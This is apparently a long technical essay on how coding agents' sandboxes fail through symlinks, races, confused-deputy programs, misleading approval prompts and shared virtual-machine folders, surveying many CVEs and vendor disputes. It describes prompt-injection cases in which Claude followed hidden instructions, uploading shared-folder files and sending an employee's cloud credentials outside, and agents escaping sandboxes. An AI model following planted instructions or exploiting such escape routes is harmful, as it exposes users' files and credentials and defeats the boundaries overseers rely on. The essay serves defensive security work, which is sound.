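Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in virtual machines, has had such flaws too. On macOS, a program on the host serves the workspace to the virtual machine. Intruder's *CVE-2026-77179* (2026) reports that this program reopened deleted files using paths it had stored earlier. If the guest had since replaced a parent directory with a symlink, the guest could read or change host files outside the workspace. The flaw scored 9.4, and Docker fixed it in version 0.42.0 in September. MITRE's *CVE-2026-18171* describes another flaw, which left a host directory writable through a second path even though the user had shared it as read-only. Docker had applied the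 restriction to one mount of the directory but not to the share underneath it.

### Which of these `openat2` would have stopped

When Sarai proposed `openat2` in 2019, he named four flaws that confining lookups to a container's root could have mitigated: CVE-2017-1002101, CVE-2018-15664, CVE-2019-5736, and a Kubernetes flaw, related to the first, that let containers delete host files.

Sarai's case is weakest for CVE-2019-5736. In that attack, a process in the container followed the magic link to runc's executable, but the restrictions in `openat2` apply only to programs that opt in. The restriction on reopening files through magic links, which he later dropped from the patch series, would probably have helped more.

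For the flaws disclosed since then, the answer has to come from how each one worked:

| Flaw | Program | Kind | Would a lookup confined to the container's root or shared directory have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2017-1002101 | Kubernetes | Static link error | Yes |
| CVE-2019-5736 | runc | Leaked handle, reached through a magic link | In part at most |
| CVE-2018-15664 | Docker | Race | Yes |
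| CVE-2021-30465 | runc | Race | Yes, if runc also mounted through the handle |
| CVE-2021-25741 | Kubernetes | Race | No, because `mount` turned the handle back into a path |
| CVE-2024-21626 | runc | Leaked handle | No |
| CVE-2025-31133 | runc | Race | No, because the target was inside the root |
| CVE-2025-52565 | runc | Race | No, for the same reason |
| CVE-2025-52881 | runc | Race | No, because runc needed one exact file |
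| CVE-2026-41568 | Docker | Race | Yes, and the fix works this way |
| CVE-2026-42306 | Docker | Race | Yes, if Docker also mounted through the handle |
| CVE-2026-41579 | runc | Static link error | Yes, and the fix works this way |
| CVE-2026-47766 | crun | Static link error | Yes |
| CVE-2026-53489 | containerd | Static link error | Probably |
| CVE-2026-77179 | Docker Sandboxes | Race | Yes, with the equivalent flag on macOS |

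`RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` keeps a lookup inside the container, but this does not protect against the three flaws from November 2025, because the dangerous files were in the container's own `/proc`. A stricter flag that refuses every symlink would have rejected the symlink that replaced `/dev/null`. It would not have confirmed that the file runc opened was the null device, so the developers added checks on the identity of the open file.

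Leaked handles need yet another remedy. In CVE-2024-21626, runc failed to close a directory handle. It did not look up a wrong path, so no rule about path resolution can compensate for the mistake.

### When an agent meets the conditions

Sarai stresses that the three flaws of November 2025 all depend on starting containers with custom mount configurations, and that people who never run untrusted images are not exposed. But building an image can also expose the host machine, because the Dockerfile, the script Docker builds it from, can define its own mounts. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees Kubernetes, gives the example of a shared service whose customers define their own containers, and notes that a malicious Dockerfile could take control of the host in some builds.

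Suppose Ana starts a container from an image she trusts, with `/work` as its only volume, and runs her agent inside. The agent can run any command in the container, but it doesn't meet the condition because runc has already finished preparing the tree and the agent had no control over the image or the mounts.

If Ana asks the agent to write and build a Dockerfile, which is a common task, the agent decides what the build mounts. The agent need not be hostile to cause an escape, since it may copy a malicious Dockerfile from a repository. The runc flaws matter most where a service accepts Dockerfiles or images from an agent but refuses requests to mount host directories. An agent with direct access to an ordinary Docker installation doesn't need them, because it could request a container with the host's whole disk mounted.

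An agent can also meet the condition without defining a container. If Ana's tools start a new container for each task but reuse the same volume, the agent can leave a symlink in the volume for the next start. The symlink was enough to exploit CVE-2017-1002101 if the new container mounted a subdirectory the agent could write to. It is safer not to mount anything at, or from, a path inside a volume reused this way.

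The `docker cp` races require even less of the agent. They need a container with a volume, an agent running in it, and someone outside copying a file. Many systems that run or test agents copy files in before a task and results out afterwards. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-41568* rates the race as low impact and describes it as difficult to exploit because of the timing. That assessment is fair for a person who occasionally copies a file, but less reassuring for an automated system that copies thousands of files into containers where agents are still running, because each copy gives an agent another attempt.

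Stopping every process in the container before copying files in would remove the race, but not symlinks that the agent left behind. Copying files out is also risky. In August 2026, Imperva's *CopyEscape* reported a flaw that let a malicious container or Docker Sandbox overwrite files on the user's machine during such a copy. The official record, MITRE's *Tar extraction in moby/go-archive can write outside the destination directory*, attributes the flaw to following links while unpacking an archive and advises users to unpack only archives they trust, which rarely include an agent's output.

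## Trusted programs that act on files the agent has written

Programs outside a sandbox routinely handle files from inside it. Docker copies them out, an editor indexes them, Git scans them, and the agent's own file tool edits them. An agent that cannot open Ana's key may still get one of these programs to open or overwrite it. The program is then a confused deputy, like a setuid program that opens a file its user is not allowed to read.

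### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy named the problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, with a story he described as nearly true. Tymshare, which sold time on its computers, had a compiler that kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

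Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler holding two sets of rights, its own and the user's, with no way to tell the operating system which set to use for a particular write. He did not blame the compiler's code, which had been correct until the operators gave it the extra permission. He also did not think it should have checked the file's name, because users sometimes had good reason to send output to another directory, and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two sets of rights, but some applications soon needed more than two.

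Hardy's solution was for the user to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user without access to the billing file cannot give the compiler a capability for it.

A coding agent's file tool is in much the same position as the compiler, because it takes file names from an agent that is supposed to have fewer rights than the tool has.

### Two parts that could not escape alone

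Claude Code had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-39861, until Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.64. The sandbox let a shell command create a symlink in the workspace that pointed outside it, though it still blocked the command from writing through the link. But when Claude Code later wrote to a path that included the link, its unsandboxed process changed the outside file without asking the user.

According to OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026), neither the sandboxed command nor the unsandboxed application could write outside the workspace alone, but together they could write anywhere, and so potentially run code outside the sandbox. To exploit the flaw reliably, an attacker also needed prompt injection, getting the model to follow instructions hidden in something it reads.

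Allowing the link was safe only if every program that followed it was also in the sandbox, and following links was safe only if nobody untrusted could create them. Testing link creation and link following separately would not have revealed the problem. The attack did not need a race, because the link could stay in place and lead to the same file every time.

Having the file tool open files with capability-relative resolution would be a better fix than blocking the creation of such links, because it stops the tool from following any link out of the workspace, wherever the link came from. Blocking creation would miss links that arrive in a cloned repository and would interfere with the many projects that use symlinks legitimately.

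*CVE-2026-55607* (GitLab, 2026) describes a later, similar flaw in how Claude Code handled Git worktrees, which are additional working copies of a repository. A malicious repository could use the flaw to overwrite files in the user's home directory and run code outside the macOS sandbox. It affected versions from 2.1.38 until the fix in 2.1.163. In November, *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox redirect an* (rulestack, 2026) described CVE-2026-88968, in which sandboxed code on macOS could again redirect a file edit outside the workspace.

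### Why one flaw has two severity scores

OSV gives CVE-2026-39861 a score of 10.0 under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System and 7.7 under version 4.0. The system calculates scores from answers to set questions. NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail* lists only the 7.7 score, which GitHub supplied.

| Question | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attack need special conditions on the target? | Not a separate question | Yes |
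| Does a user have to take part? | No | Yes, passively |
| Does the harm extend beyond the vulnerable system? | Yes | No |
| Score | 10.0 | 7.7 |

Both the formulas and the answers differ. CVE-2026-55607 has the same version 3.1 answers as CVE-2026-39861, except that a user has to take part and the harm stays within one system. It scores 8.8, so those two answers account for 1.2 points, about half of the gap.

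The newer answers describe the attack's conditions better, since the attack requires someone to be running the agent and the model to read untrusted content. The answer about the extent of the harm is harder to defend for a sandbox escape, unless the assessors regarded Ana's whole computer as the vulnerable system. For an operator who relies on the sandbox to protect the rest of the computer, 7.7 is probably too low.

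### What Claude Code's shell sandbox covers

The sandbox surrounds shell commands only. Anthropic's documentation lists many things that run outside it:

| What runs | In the sandbox? | What limits it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands that Claude runs, including those of its subagents, and the processes they start | Yes, by default once the user turns it on | |
| Built-in tools for reading and editing files or fetching web pages | No | Permission rules |
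| Hooks, local tool servers, language servers, plugin monitors and small helper commands | No | Nothing; they have the user's full access |
| Commands that the user has excluded from the sandbox | No | Permission rules and prompts |
| Commands that fail in the sandbox and that Claude retries outside it | No | An approval step that depends on the settings |
| Commands that the user types into Claude Code | Usually not | Nothing |

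On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox works only inside the Linux subsystem WSL2. If a required component is missing on any system, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox, but administrators can make it refuse to start instead.

Excluding a command from the sandbox can create a new deputy. Docker, for example, does not work in the sandbox, so people who need it may exclude its commands. Anthropic warns that if an excluded tool acts on a file in the working directory, Claude can write that file and then run the tool with the user's full access. Anything the file can make the tool do then also happens outside the sandbox.

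Anthropic tries to keep sandboxed commands from supplying instructions to programs outside the sandbox. Even in the workspace, the sandbox blocks writes to Claude Code's own settings and hooks, Git's hooks and configuration, shell startup files, and the settings directories of some popular code editors. Rules that allow writing to the workspace don't override these blocks. Removing them requires turning off filesystem isolation completely, which a repository's own settings can't do.

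### Pillar's findings in July 2026

Other products have needed the same kind of protection. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) of the security company Pillar reported seven ways to escape the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. They say that in almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe.

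Four of the seven clearly match that description. In each, the agent wrote a file where it was allowed to, and the editor or one of its extensions later acted on that file outside the sandbox. The other three had different causes: a service with broad access to the machine that sandboxed agents could reach, a list of safe commands that matched commands by name, and a macOS sandbox that allowed everything its rules did not forbid.

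| Product | Findings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Three, plus the exposed service | All fixed, two of them in version 3.0 |
| Codex | One, plus the exposed service | Both fixed; OpenAI paid a bounty for the first at high severity |
| Gemini CLI | The exposed service | Fixed |
| Antigravity | Two | Google accepted both as valid but lowered their priority |

Google considered the Antigravity flaws difficult to exploit, because an attacker would need to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch them, and objects that developers face exactly this risk every day when they use coding agents. The objection is persuasive, and Anthropic fixed CVE-2026-39861 even though it also depended on the model reading hostile content.

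### Why perfect path resolution does not prevent this

In CVE-2026-39861 a lookup ended outside the workspace, so `RESOLVE_BENEATH` would have blocked it. In the four Pillar findings about written files, the danger comes from what the program outside does with a file's contents. Path resolution can work correctly, with the agent writing an ordinary file in the workspace and the program opening exactly that file.

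Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, showed that capabilities cannot solve this part of the problem. They began with a definition. A program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every storage location that the attacker wants to change, at least one of two conditions holds at the end of every run:

- The location ends up with the same value whatever the attacker does.
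- The attacker could have written that value there directly.

If neither condition holds, the attacker has used the program to make a change it could not have made alone. Hardy's compiler meets neither condition, and capabilities fix the problem because the user cannot supply a capability for the billing file.

Suppose a program copies location A into location B. The attacker may write to A, but only the program may write to B. B ends up holding whatever value the attacker puts in A. The first condition fails because the attacker controls the result, and the second fails because the attacker has no access to B. Capabilities don't help, because the program already has the capability for B and the attacker never needs one.

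The attacker may need even less control. In another of their examples, the program uses a single true-or-false value from the attacker to choose which of two numbers to write. A project setting that turns an automatic action on or off can work the same way.

Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities prevent every such attack if the trusted program never holds a capability for anything the attacker wants to change but cannot write to directly. They considered this condition too strict for almost any practical program. An editor on Ana's machine fails it if the editor can write to her home directory.

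They propose tracking where data comes from instead. Each value carries a label for the least trusted party that has influenced it, and the system refuses to write a value to a location whose owner requires more trust than that. If the labels also reflect choices the program makes based on untrusted data, this prevents every confused-deputy attack in the small programming language they studied. The result covers only writes, so it does not apply to a deputy that reveals Ana's key.

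The system also needs exceptions. The compiler's bill might depend on the size of a user's source file, and the user is supposed to have that much influence over it. With a coding agent, such exceptions are normal, because Ana asked for the code in order to run it. If no trusted program could use anything the agent wrote, the agent would be useless to her.

Cohen and colleagues propose a rougher form of tracking that records whether the user, the repository or the agent created a file, and monitors for trusted programs that run something the agent wrote. Pillar sells a product based on this idea. This tracking can reveal an escape even if nobody predicted which file the attacker would use, but a record made after the program has run does not prevent the damage.

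### The GhostApproval dispute

Many products ask the user before the agent changes a file, relying on the user to catch what the software misses. In July 2026, Wiz reported that six coding assistants would follow a symlink in a malicious repository and write to a file outside the workspace. Wiz named the problem GhostApproval because the approval prompt could show the link's harmless name instead of its target.

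| Assistant | What the user saw before the write | Response by July 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Nothing; it offered to undo the change afterwards | Fixed in language server 1.69.0, as CVE-2026-12958 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's path | Fixed on May 22 |
| Cursor | A proposed edit under the link's path | Fixed in version 3.0, with the failed link check that let such writes through |
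| Augment | Nothing | Acknowledged, but not fixed |
| Windsurf | Nothing; accept and reject buttons appeared afterwards | Acknowledged, but not fixed |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | Rejected as outside the threat model |

Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* advised people who use Augment or Windsurf to watch for updates.

Anthropic argued that the user in Wiz's scenario had consented twice, first by confirming that they trusted the directory when Claude Code asked before the session started, and later by approving an edit in that directory. Anthropic regarded a malicious symlink in a trusted directory, followed by an explicit approval, as outside what Claude Code is meant to defend against.

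Wiz called this position coherent but replied that informed consent requires accurate information. Someone who approves a change to a project's settings file has not meaningfully agreed to change a different file in their home directory. In Wiz's test, the model had identified the real kind of file in its reasoning, but the product did not pass this information on to the user. Wiz said it had no definitive answer to the design question, but that most of the companies had treated the behaviour as a vulnerability and fixed it, though by its own count three of the six had.

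Anthropic also disputed the timing. Wiz reported the problem on February 14, and Anthropic closed the report the next day. On July 7, the day before publication, Anthropic told Wiz that a symlink warning for edits and writes had shipped in version 2.1.32 on February 5. It said the warning came from an internal review, and that an earlier refusal to comment had been an automatic reply.

That would mean Wiz's report did not prompt the warning. It doesn't explain Wiz's result, though, because Wiz lists Claude Code version 2.1.42, which is newer than the version with the warning. Perhaps the warning did not yet cover the case Wiz tested. Wiz says versions from 2.1.173 on resolve symlinks and warn users before writing to sensitive files.

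In May, Adversa AI published related research, called SymJack, showing that a user could approve a file copy that looked innocent but changed the agent's own configuration. According to SecurityWeek's *'SymJack' Attack Turns AI Coding Agents Into Supply Chain Attack Delivery Systems*, Google replied that writing after explicit approval was intended behaviour, Cursor said it already knew of the issue, and Anthropic called it out of scope. xAI and GitHub had not responded. A few weeks later, Anthropic changed Claude Code to resolve symlinks before asking for approval and to show the real destination.

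The dispute continued in November. In *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘*, the Korean journalist 송 (2026) reported a researcher's finding that Claude Code's extension for the editor VS Code, which has more than 30 million installations, still showed only the link's path in its approval prompt in version 2.1.322. According to the researcher, Anthropic replied that the prompt itself was a sufficient safeguard and that the details it displayed were not a security control.

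The researcher asked why Claude Code prompts for approval before following a symlink if trusting a workspace means trusting every link in it. A prompt is useful only if the user can tell which requests to approve and which to refuse. Trust given at the start of a session also can't cover links that arrive later. In the researcher's example, an attacker takes over a colleague's account and puts a symlink in a shared repository, and everyone else receives it the next time they synchronize. In CVE-2026-39861, the agent's own command could create the link after the user had trusted the directory.

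### How much an approval is worth

Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and concluded that people pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. The figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all of them were harmless. A better test would measure how often people refuse dangerous requests.

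Even a careful user has little chance of noticing a problem when a prompt hides its target. If the prompt looks like every other one, users will approve it about 93% of the time, according to the best available estimate. If the agent asks again after a refusal, and the second decision is independent of the first, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.07², or about 99.5%. A real user might become suspicious after refusing once, but the agent could have a plausible reason to ask again.

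Anthropic reports that its sandbox reduced the number of permission prompts by 84%. People may read the remaining prompts more carefully, but many commands then run without anyone looking at them. The user has to rely on the sandbox and on every unsandboxed program that reads the files those commands leave behind.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This may be a sensible way to catch an agent that has misunderstood its task, but it is a poor way to catch a single bad write, which can finish before anyone interrupts.

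### Testing the remedies

Wiz recommends that products resolve symlinks before showing a prompt, warn when the target is outside the workspace, and write nothing until the user agrees. Anthropic and Pillar both argue for treating a project's configuration as untrusted. Each of these addresses a different part of the problem:

| Remedy | A write through a link without a prompt (CVE-2026-39861) | A prompt that hides the target (GhostApproval) | A workspace file that a trusted program later runs |
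|---|---|---|---|
| Show the resolved target | No effect without a prompt | Helps a user who reads it | No effect, because the target really is in the workspace |
| Write only after approval | Helps if the prompt also shows the target | Necessary but not sufficient | Helps only if the user recognizes the danger in the contents |
| Treat workspace configuration as untrusted | Does not stop the write | Does not stop the write | Works for the files it covers |
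| Run the trusted program under the agent's limits | Stops the write | Stops the write | Confines the damage |

Even if the product shows the user the target, the target can change while the user is deciding. This is a check-then-use race, and the user may take several seconds or much longer to answer. The product should therefore open the target before asking, describe the file it has opened, and write through the same file descriptor after the user agrees. If it has to look the path up again, it should use capability-relative resolution and refuse to write if the result has changed.

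Making the agent wait for approval before it writes a file fixes the worst behaviour that Wiz found. An undo button is not enough, because another program may read the changed file before the user clicks undo. Restoring a configuration file does not reverse what a program did after loading it.

Treating configuration as untrusted has already prevented some attacks on Claude Code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the user had agreed to anything, because Claude Code processed a project's settings at startup. Anthropic fixed each flaw by making Claude Code wait until the user had accepted the trust prompt. More recently, Digital Matters' *Claude Code Permission Modes* (2026) reported that Claude Code now ignores repository settings that would bypass permission prompts and starts in manual mode instead.

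A repository's settings can still loosen Claude Code's sandbox in some ways unless the user or an administrator has locked them. Waiting to apply a setting until the user trusts the project doesn't protect against what the agent writes afterwards, so the sandbox also needs its list of protected files. Like other deny rules, the list can be incomplete, because a new editor extension may treat a file that isn't on it as instructions without Anthropic knowing.

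Build scripts, tests and lists of software dependencies all determine what code runs, but the sandbox can't block the agent from editing them, because that is much of what a coding agent is for. Asking Ana to approve every change would bring back the prompts that the sandbox was meant to remove.

Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the same policy as the agent wherever possible. Anthropic's documentation similarly suggests running Claude Code itself in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program, so that the file tools, hooks and local tool servers share one boundary with the shell commands. A file tool inside the boundary can still make mistakes, but the agent can no longer use it to get Ana's full access. Claude Cowork applies the idea by running the agent's code in a virtual machine.

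The boundary has to include any program that later uses the files the agent has written. If Ana keeps the agent in a container but opens `/work` in an editor on her own machine, the editor's extensions may run the agent's code outside the container. Running the project's tests in an ordinary terminal does the same. She can avoid this by running the tests in the container and turning off the editor's automatic features for that directory, at least until she has reviewed the changes.

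## Hiding outside files behind mount namespaces, Landlock and virtual machines

The operating system has two ways to restrict the agent's shell commands, which `openat2` does not confine. It can give a command's process a file tree without the outside files, so that no path leads to them. Or it can leave the tree as it is and refuse access to an outside file, whatever name the process uses for it.

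In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine instructions but also told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Anthropic reports that Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that look for instructions from someone other than the user could not detect the attack, because the employee had entered the prompt. Hiding the credentials from Claude's file tree would have stopped the attack regardless of who entered the prompt.

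### A private file tree

On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, a small open-source program that starts a command in its own mount namespace and so gives it a private file tree. To run a command that can reach only `/work` and the system's own programs, it would go through these steps:

1. It creates a new mount namespace with an empty directory as the root.
2. It bind-mounts `/usr` there read-only, and `/work` with write access.
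3. It switches the process to the new root and detaches the old one.
4. It starts the command.

The command then finds no `/home`, so the symlink `/work/shared`, which points to `/home/ana`, doesn't resolve. Swapping directories during a lookup doesn't allow an escape either, because every ordinary path starts and ends in the new tree.

The command can still reach outside files in two ways. It can read Ana's key through the hard link `/work/spare.txt`, since `/work` is visible, and it can use a directory handle inherited from outside, as in runc. Mounting safely is easier in bubblewrap than in runc because Ana, not the author of an image, chooses most of what is mounted. But if bubblewrap has to mount something at a path inside `/work`, an earlier command may have left a symlink there.

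Claude Code's default policy hides much less than this example does. Sandboxed commands can read most of the disk, so they can read Ana's key unless she adds a rule against it.

bubblewrap also sets up its mounts before the command starts, which makes it hard to protect files that don't exist yet. The sandbox runtime, Anthropic's separate program for isolating the whole of Claude Code, has the same difficulty. On Linux, Anthropic warns, the runtime builds its list of protected files once, at launch. It protects the Git hooks at the root of the project, but not those of a repository that the agent clones or creates later. Anthropic therefore advises users to review anything the session created after an unattended run.

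### Rules the kernel applies to every access

On macOS, the same runtime uses the built-in sandbox, Seatbelt, and checks its rules when a write happens, so they also cover files and repositories created during the session. A program supplies a profile, a list of rules about what a process may do, and the kernel applies the profile to that process and the ones it starts.

Seatbelt compares rules with a file's resolved path. On a Mac, `/tmp` is a symlink to `/private/tmp`, so a rule for `/tmp` would match nothing, and Anthropic tells users to write `/private/tmp` in their settings. The mistake is a nuisance in a permission but dangerous in a prohibition, which would then block nothing. If a profile allows whatever its rules do not forbid, its author has to foresee every dangerous file, as one of Pillar's findings in July showed.

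Landlock, which joined the Linux kernel in version 5.13 in 2021, identifies files by their place in the directory tree. It works as follows:

1. A program opens a directory, such as `/work`, and gives the kernel the handle with a list of permitted operations.
2. The program asks the kernel to apply these rules to itself. It cannot undo this, and every process it starts inherits the rules.
3. When one of those processes opens a file, the kernel resolves the path as usual, then looks upward from the file through the directories above it.
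4. If none of them has a rule that permits the operation, the kernel refuses.

The rule belongs to the directory itself, so renaming `/work` does not change what it covers. A symlink to Ana's key does not give access to it, because the kernel searches upward from the key itself and finds no rule. Unlike a mount namespace, Landlock also stops a command from opening the key through an inherited handle to `/home/ana`, because the kernel checks each new open. A handle to the key itself still works if it was opened before the rules applied.

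Landlock allows access through a hard link that already exists in `/work`, because the kernel looks upward from the name that the process used. But Landlock stops a confined process from creating a link or moving a file if that would give the process more access.

Landlock has covered more operations over time. Until Linux 6.2, it could not prevent a process from truncating an outside file, which destroys data without opening the file. Versions up to 2025 did not cover reading a file's size and dates or changing its permissions and owner. A command running under Ana's account could learn that her key exists and loosen the key's permissions so that other users could read it. A sandbox can fill some of these gaps with read-only mounts or seccomp, a Linux feature that blocks chosen system calls. Seccomp alone cannot confine a process to `/work`, because its filters cannot read the path that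 a program passes to the kernel.

A program that uses Landlock has to check which version the kernel supports. If the kernel is too old for a protection, the developer must decide whether the program should exit or run without it. Running without it lets the program work on more machines, but users may then believe they have a protection that isn't there.

### A second kernel

bubblewrap, Landlock and Seatbelt all leave the agent's commands talking directly to the kernel that guards Ana's files. A bug in almost any system call they can reach may therefore defeat the boundary, even if every rule is right. NVIDIA advises developers to use virtualization so that the sandbox does not share the host's kernel.

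gVisor, which Google released in 2018, puts a substitute kernel in between. This is an ordinary program that carries out most Linux system calls itself. When a confined command opens a file, gVisor looks up the path in its own version of the tree, and fetches the contents from the host only if the file belongs to a directory that the operator has supplied. gVisor itself may use only a limited set of the host's system calls. An attacker would usually have to take control of gVisor first, and then find a flaw in the part of the host kernel that gVisor can still reach. The extra step slows programs that make many system calls, as builds and file searches often do.

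A virtual machine runs a complete guest kernel on simulated hardware. The hypervisor, which creates that hardware, keeps the guest's memory and disk separate from the host's. The guest normally uses a virtual disk and cannot reach the host's files unless someone shares a folder with it.

| Mechanism | Why an outside file is out of reach | What enforces the limit | What Ana has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
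| Mount namespace | No path in the process's tree leads to it | Host kernel | The kernel, the mount setup, and the absence of leaked handles |
| Landlock | No directory above it has a rule allowing the access | Host kernel | The kernel, and rules that cover every relevant operation |
| Seatbelt | Its resolved path is not permitted | macOS kernel | The kernel and the profile |
| gVisor | It is missing from the tree that gVisor provides | gVisor and the host kernel | gVisor, and the host system calls it uses |
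| Virtual machine | It is on neither the virtual disk nor a shared folder | Hypervisor and the host's file-sharing program | Both of those, and the choice of folder to share |

### Shared folders and path resolution

An agent in a virtual machine with no access to Ana's project would be safe but not much use to her. Once she shares `/work`, a program on the host has to translate the guest's requests into operations on her disk, so path resolution becomes part of the security boundary again.

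With VirtioFS, a common way of sharing folders with Linux guests, the guest kernel does most of the path resolution. It looks up one name at a time through the host, each in a directory it has already found. The host program can keep a handle for each of those directories, so that renaming them does no harm. If it instead stores paths and looks them up later, it reintroduces the check-then-use problem, as Docker Sandboxes did in a flaw that Docker fixed in September. The host program also has to check every request itself, because an agent that controls the guest kernel can send requests that an uncompromised kernel would not.

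A symlink in the folder can lead to different files in the guest and on the host. If a command in the guest follows `/work/shared`, the guest kernel resolves `/home/ana` in the guest's tree, where there is no key. If a program on the host follows the same link, it reaches Ana's real home directory. Testing from inside the sandbox would therefore not reveal that the link is dangerous when her editor follows it.

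Claude Cowork offers three modes for a shared folder. Anthropic describes them as a way to control risk more finely. It also lets company administrators limit which folders employees can mount.

| Mode | Can code in the guest read the files? | Can it change them? | Can it delete them? | Can it leave a file for a host program to run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read-write, no delete | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
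| Read-write | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Read-only mode removes most of the danger to the host, since the agent cannot leave symlinks or altered settings in the folder. It doesn't keep the folder's contents secret. The host has to enforce the mode, because an agent with administrator rights in the guest could undo a restriction enforced only there.

The no-delete mode helps when an agent misunderstands a request to tidy up. It helps much less against a hostile agent, which can still destroy a document by erasing its contents. The mode also has to handle programs that save a file by writing a new copy and renaming it over the old one. Blocking the rename would break those programs, but allowing it would give the agent another way to destroy the original.

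### Anthropic's three deployments

Anthropic has built products on four of these mechanisms, all except Landlock, for users with different needs and different abilities to supervise an agent.

| Product | Isolation | Files that the agent's code can reach | What runs outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | A temporary filesystem for one session | The software that manages containers and network access |
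| Claude Code, with its sandbox on | bubblewrap or Seatbelt on the user's machine | Most of the disk to read, the workspace to write | File tools, hooks and local tool servers |
| Cowork, first version | Virtual machine on the user's machine | The chosen folder and a `.claude` folder | The desktop application, but not the agent loop |
| Cowork, later local version | Virtual machine on the user's machine | Folders the user has connected | The agent loop, file tools and local tool servers |

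The user's disk isn't present when claude.ai runs code, so Anthropic worried mainly about protecting its own servers and keeping customers separate from each other. Claude Code relies on a developer who can read a shell command before approving it. Anthropic did not expect the office workers who use Cowork to judge such commands, so Cowork started with the strongest boundary of the three on a user's own computer.

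In Cowork's first version, even the agent loop, the program that passes messages to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses, ran in the virtual machine. No process outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant the agent an exception. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to run each command inside it.

Anthropic moved the loop out because any failure while the virtual machine was starting made Cowork unusable. With the loop on the host, Claude could still answer the user and help find the fault. Anthropic also moved local tool servers to the host because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, broke when it was updated, and sometimes needed to work with other host programs, such as databases.

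The virtual machine still confined the code that Claude ran, so Anthropic judged the effect on security minimal. But Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says the loop also reads and writes files in connected folders. The application's own permission system, rather than the hypervisor, limits those operations. Code in the virtual machine can change the same folder while the loop is using it, so the file tools have to resist the symlinks and races that defeated file tools in Claude Code and Cursor.

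Cowork handles a missing sandbox well. If the virtual machine cannot start, file and web tools still work, but shell commands return a message that the workspace is unavailable. Claude Code instead runs commands without a sandbox by default if a sandbox component is missing.

### Mature layers and custom parts

Anthropic reviewed these deployments in May 2026 and concluded that the standard isolation layers (gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors) had been dependable, but its own additions had failed. Engineers had expected this and had concentrated their review of claude.ai on the newer parts around gVisor.

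The failure Anthropic had in mind was in a proxy it wrote to control Cowork's network access. Someone put hidden instructions and their own access key in a file in the shared folder. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that person's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because it was going to Anthropic, an approved destination. No file outside the folder was involved, so even a perfect filesystem boundary would not have stopped the upload.

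Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* describes a later flaw, also in a custom part. Claude's desktop application checked that the virtual machine's disk image was present and had the right version marker, but did not verify the image's contents before starting the machine. An attacker who could already run code under the user's account on a Mac could alter the image, and from then on control the virtual machine and reach the folders mounted in it. Versions after 1.2278.0 fix this.

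Anthropic's observation is good advice about where to look for mistakes, and it fits the flaws in coding agents' own path checks. It is weaker evidence that mature layers are safe, because it comes from one company's experience over about two years. Three full escapes were disclosed in runc, a mature layer, in November 2025.

### SharedRoot

Two months after Anthropic's review, researchers at the security company Accomplish AI published SharedRoot, an escape from Cowork's virtual machine on macOS. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that the researchers disclosed it on July 23 and estimated that about 500,000 people running local sessions had been exposed.

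The escape depended on two weaknesses. The first was CVE-2026-46331, a Linux kernel flaw with a severity of nearly 8 out of 10, which let an ordinary user in the guest become its administrator. The second was a design decision to mount the whole host filesystem as writable in the virtual machine, for use only by the guest's administrator. Once the agent had used the flaw to become administrator, it could reach every file that the logged-in Mac user could, including keys and cloud credentials.

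The agent needed both the kernel flaw and the mount to reach files outside the folder Ana had connected. The flaw alone would have given it control of only a disposable virtual machine and that folder. Researchers find flaws of this type in Linux fairly often, and a virtual machine is supposed to limit the damage from them by putting the hypervisor behind the guest kernel. Here the agent could reach the files without breaking the hypervisor, because the host had already shared them with the virtual machine.

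Anthropic had written in May that nothing on the host was visible to the guest except the chosen folder and the `.claude` folder. In the setup that the researchers attacked, this was true only for the guest's ordinary users, not for its administrator. Anthropic had also said that only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if an agent gained administrator rights in the guest. The limit to connected folders evidently depended on the guest. An operator can check any virtual machine for this weakness by assuming that the agent controls the guest completely and listing the host files it could then open.

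Oren Yomtov, who led the research, told The Hacker News that after his team connected one folder to a new session and sent a short message, the agent read and wrote files far outside the folder without any permission prompt. Anthropic closed the report as "informative", a label companies use for reports they consider useful but do not plan to treat as vulnerabilities, and issued no direct fix.

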